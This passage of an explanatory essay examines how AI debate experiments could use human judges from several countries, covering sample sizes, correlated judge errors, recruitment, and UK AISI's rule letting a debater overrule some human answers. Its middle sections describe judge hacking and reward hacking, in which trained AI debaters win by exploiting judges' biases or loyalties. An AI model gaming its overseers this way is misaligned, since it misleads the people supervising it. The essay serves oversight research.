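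Standard planning tools can make a small sample look adequate. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people to test whether the protocol's effect depended on judges' prior beliefs. They assumed a "medium" effect, a conventional size that statistical software offers. This was reasonable for their purpose, but when comparing two countries' gaps, a medium effect means a difference of 50 points, and a researcher who assumed one would recruit about 125 people.

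The cost isn't prohibitive. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. At that rate, 3,136 judges would cost about $14,000 before bonuses and the recruitment website's fees.

The researcher would also need fewer people if each judge gave several verdicts. If each judged ten debates, with the truth congenial in five of them, and individuals' gaps had a standard deviation of 20 points within each country, about 220 people per country would be enough. But she would still need many claims. If she used one claim in Sweden and a different one in Britain, she couldn't tell a national difference from a difference between the claims.

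### Would judges from different countries correct one another?

The strongest argument for an international pool is that people in different countries make different mistakes. In the harder example, suppose the truth about a claim suits 80% of the judges in one country and 20% in another. If half of the pool comes from each country, s is ½ and a majority of 101 judges is right 84% of the time. If all the judges came from the second country, the majority would be right only 21% of the time.

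With panels of five, average accuracy is about 59% with or without mixing. But mixing removes the topics on which the pool is reliably wrong. This matters more in training than in a one-off experiment, because a debater that learns from verdicts will tend to find those topics.

Mixing works only if s differs between the countries. Young and colleagues' analysis of world opinion surveys found that people everywhere disagree mainly about cultural issues. If the Britons, Swedes and Poles who take paid online studies tend to take the same side on immigration, a pool drawn from all three countries is as lopsided as a pool drawn from one.

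Experiments with AI judges show how little a panel gains when its members share their mistakes. *SLMJury* tested small language models at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best of ten three-model juries in *SLMJury* (2026) reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single model. The paper gives the variance of the panel's error rate as

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where K is the number of judges, ε the error rate of each and ρ the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred judges give about as steady a result as five independent ones. People from different countries are probably less alike than the best language models are, but nobody should assume that their errors are unrelated just because their passports differ.

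Recruitment rules can make a pool less international than it looks. Carro's first-language rule leaves out most Swedes and Poles. Liu's looser rule lets in fluent second-language speakers, but they may be better educated and read more foreign news than their neighbours.

A study open to several countries may still get very few participants from some of them. Connor's study was open to Dutch members of Prolific, but only 2% of the participants, about 15 people, were Dutch. At that rate, getting the 1,568 Dutch judges needed for the comparison above would require recruiting some 78,000 people in total. Researchers therefore need to set a quota for each country and check beforehand that the recruitment website has enough members there.

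Online workers also differ from their compatriots. In Arechar's sixteen-country study they were better educated than the general population in some countries, and debate researchers filter them further by approval record. This matters for a study of Poles in general, which needs a sample that resembles Poland. But a developer who will keep using the same website needs to know what share of its Polish members find a claim congenial, even if the share among all Poles is very different.

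Foreign judges may also know too little about a dispute to judge it. One of Irving and Askell's conditions for an informative debate experiment is that the judge can check at least some facts. They compare a debate without checkable facts to an argument over a coin toss that only the debaters saw. A Brazilian judging a debate about Swedish refugee policy has no group to protect but may be unable to catch a false statement about Swedish law.

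The model can express this trade-off. Suppose foreign judges have no accuracy gap on the topic but their ignorance costs them k points of accuracy. They do better than a local pool only if

k < d(½ − s)

With a 20-point gap and a local pool in which 20% find the truth congenial, the biased locals are the better judges if foreigners lose more than 6 points by not knowing the country. On claims whose truth suits most locals, the locals are better however little foreigners lose. Foreign judges therefore seem most useful where debaters can quote evidence that anyone can check, such as a table of figures.

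Judges from different countries can also disagree without either side being mistaken. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists "biased and context-sensitive judgement" and "plural and contested values" as two of five separate bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. If Swedes and Indians disagree about what a table shows, at least one side has misread it, but both may have judged well if they disagree about whether a policy is fair. A vote on the policy would then only reflect which country sent more judges.

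### Juries and judge hacking

Judge hacking is when a debater wins by exploiting a weakness in the judge. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues summarise, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a hard claim into smaller ones until they reach something a person can judge, so an error about a small claim can decide the large one. Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk, but they expect no help from a larger jury if most of its members share a bias.

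Breaking claims into smaller questions doesn't necessarily avoid the topics that divide people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes that some of these questions may still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much weight one experiment deserves.

Judge hacking is a realistic worry. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues trained AI debaters in front of a weaker AI judge. The debaters did less reward hacking (earning high marks without doing the task well) than systems trained in the usual way on another AI's ratings, but Kenton's team still expect debaters to hack the judge unless developers restrict what debaters can do. Their judge was an AI similar in design to the debaters, and human judges may fail in other ways. For example, a debater might exploit judges' loyalties by learning that a certain claim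 always appeals to them.

Carro's team tested panels of AI judges as well as human ones, after instructing some of the models to hold a false general belief. When the seven members of a panel were copies of one model, discussion changed accuracy from 51% to 48%, possibly by chance. When the members were different models playing people of different backgrounds, discussion raised it from 58% to 64%.

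The difference seems to come from which judges changed their answers. In the panels of copies, 16.5% of the outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answer, whereas only 8.6% of the outnumbered judges who were wrong adopted the right one. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. The outnumbered judge switched 54% of the time, and members of the majority switched 5% of the time.

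These are AI models, and Carro's team changed the models and the invented backgrounds together, so nobody knows which change helped. In an international panel of people, though, the outnumbered judge will sometimes be the only one from her country. If she tends to give way as the models did, discussion would make her errors less independent of the other judges' errors, and that independence was the reason for inviting her. It is safer to collect each judge's verdict before anyone talks.

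Taking judges' confidence into account might also improve a jury's verdict. Carro's human judges were right 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the verdicts. But these judges had little at stake in topics like supersonic aircraft. On a divisive topic, people might be most confident when the wrong answer suits their group. Suppose 59 judges are right with an average confidence of 60, and 41 are wrong with an average confidence of 90. A simple majority vote gets the answer right, but weighting the votes by confidence gives the wrong answer, by 3,690 to 3,540.

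### Letting a debater overrule the judge

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has proposed ways to deal with systematic human error. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, is about how to train AI systems well on the judgements of people who know less than the systems do. Besides confidence weighting and pooling, it suggests studying whether people judge better with more time, with a chance to question the AI, or with help from weaker AI systems. It also calls for experiments on stability, which test whether small changes in an oversight method's inputs can produce very different outputs. Researchers could extend these experiments to the judges by replacing those from one country with judges from another.

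UK AISI goes further in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and proposes changing the rules of debate. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. UK AISI assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Under the new rule, Bob may pick any set of questions up to that share and replace the human answers with his own. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds no matter which such set contains the errors.

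Suppose ε is 1% and questions about vaccines make up 0.5% of all questions. Bob can then overwrite every human answer about vaccines, and Alice has to win without relying on them. This setup suits errors from group identity because they probably cluster in a few topics.

Bob can't write out a decision for every possible question in advance, so UK AISI suggests copying him before the main debate begins. The copy, Cliff, only says whether Bob overrules the human answer to a given question. The developers reset Cliff after every question so that he doesn't remember earlier ones. They also ask him a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't overrule people more often than the rule allows.

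The proposal assumes that people get at most 1% of questions wrong, but doesn't specify which questions. That may be true of the questions people meet in ordinary life, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which people get wrong. Measuring errors on the questions debaters actually ask avoids this problem, but makes the assumption harder to justify.

One commenter on the post also asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with the human ones. Another suggested giving some questions to larger, more expert teams with more time, or raising ε until the method stops making progress and then lowering it a little.

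The first commenter also worried that the rule is too strict. In a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running, the answers relevant to that program are a tiny share of all answers about programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose even when she is right. A narrow political claim, such as whether crime rose in a few Norwegian towns, could have a similar problem. The rule makes it harder for false claims to win, but it will also cause some true ones to lose.

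UK AISI intends the rule for errors whose location is unknown and hopes other methods will handle errors whose location is known. If a survey finds that Swedish judges divide over refugees, researchers know where to look for errors and can adjust the pool for that topic instead of giving Bob more power.

### A design for an international experiment

The researcher would first survey each country to find out which factual claims divide people there and along what line, such as party, religion, region or a referendum vote. She would then choose some claims that divide only one of the countries, some that divide all of them, and some that divide none. The neutral claims serve as a control, like the skin cream problem in the American experiment. If Polish judges do worse than British ones on the neutral claims too, the likely cause is language or practice at judging debates, and she shouldn't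 count that gap as bias.

On every disputed topic, the correct answer should favor one side in some debates and the other side in others. The simplest way to arrange this is to have the AI systems argue about a covariance table and to reverse its column headings for half of the judges, as in the American experiment. The designer should also vary which side speaks first, since the order may have influenced the verdicts in Liu and colleagues' detective debates.

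Some days before the debate, she should ask judges how probable they think the claim is and, separately, which group they belong to. In Sorace and Hobolt's experiment, reminding Britons of their Brexit identity shifted their guesses about the economy, so asking about identity just before the debate could create part of the gap she wants to measure. With both answers, she can compare judges from different groups who gave the claim the same probability. She will find few such judges if nearly everyone in a group believes the same thing, so claims on which the groups' opinions overlap are more useful than the most notorious ones.

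If her pool is still lopsided, she can weight the votes. When 80 of 100 judges come from one side, counting each vote from the other side four times gives both sides equal influence. The result is noisier, about as reliable as one from 64 equally weighted votes. Weighting also assumes that the 20 judges from the smaller side resemble the people they stand in for.

Choosing judges by how often they agree with their colleagues would be a mistake here. Irving and Askell mention agreement with other judges as one possible way to find good ones, but warn that any such filter could introduce bias. In the table above, when the truth suits 20% of the pool, the majority of 101 judges is wrong 79% of the time. Filtering for agreement on such claims would mostly remove the judges who got them right.

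Recchia and colleagues recommend checking whether an oversight method beats simply deferring to the AI being evaluated. An international study should report this check for each country before giving any overall average. Each country's results should also show accuracy separately for congenial and uncongenial claims, with the number of judges behind each figure.

When the groups in a well-built pool still reach opposite verdicts, taking a vote may be the wrong response. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and his co-authors asked whether any argument could win over a judge who already believes the false statement. They suggested it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge with confidence. A developer could leave the conflicting verdicts out of the training data or send the questions to people with more time and expertise. If the verdicts are left out, though, the AI system gets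 no guidance from debate on the questions that divide people most.
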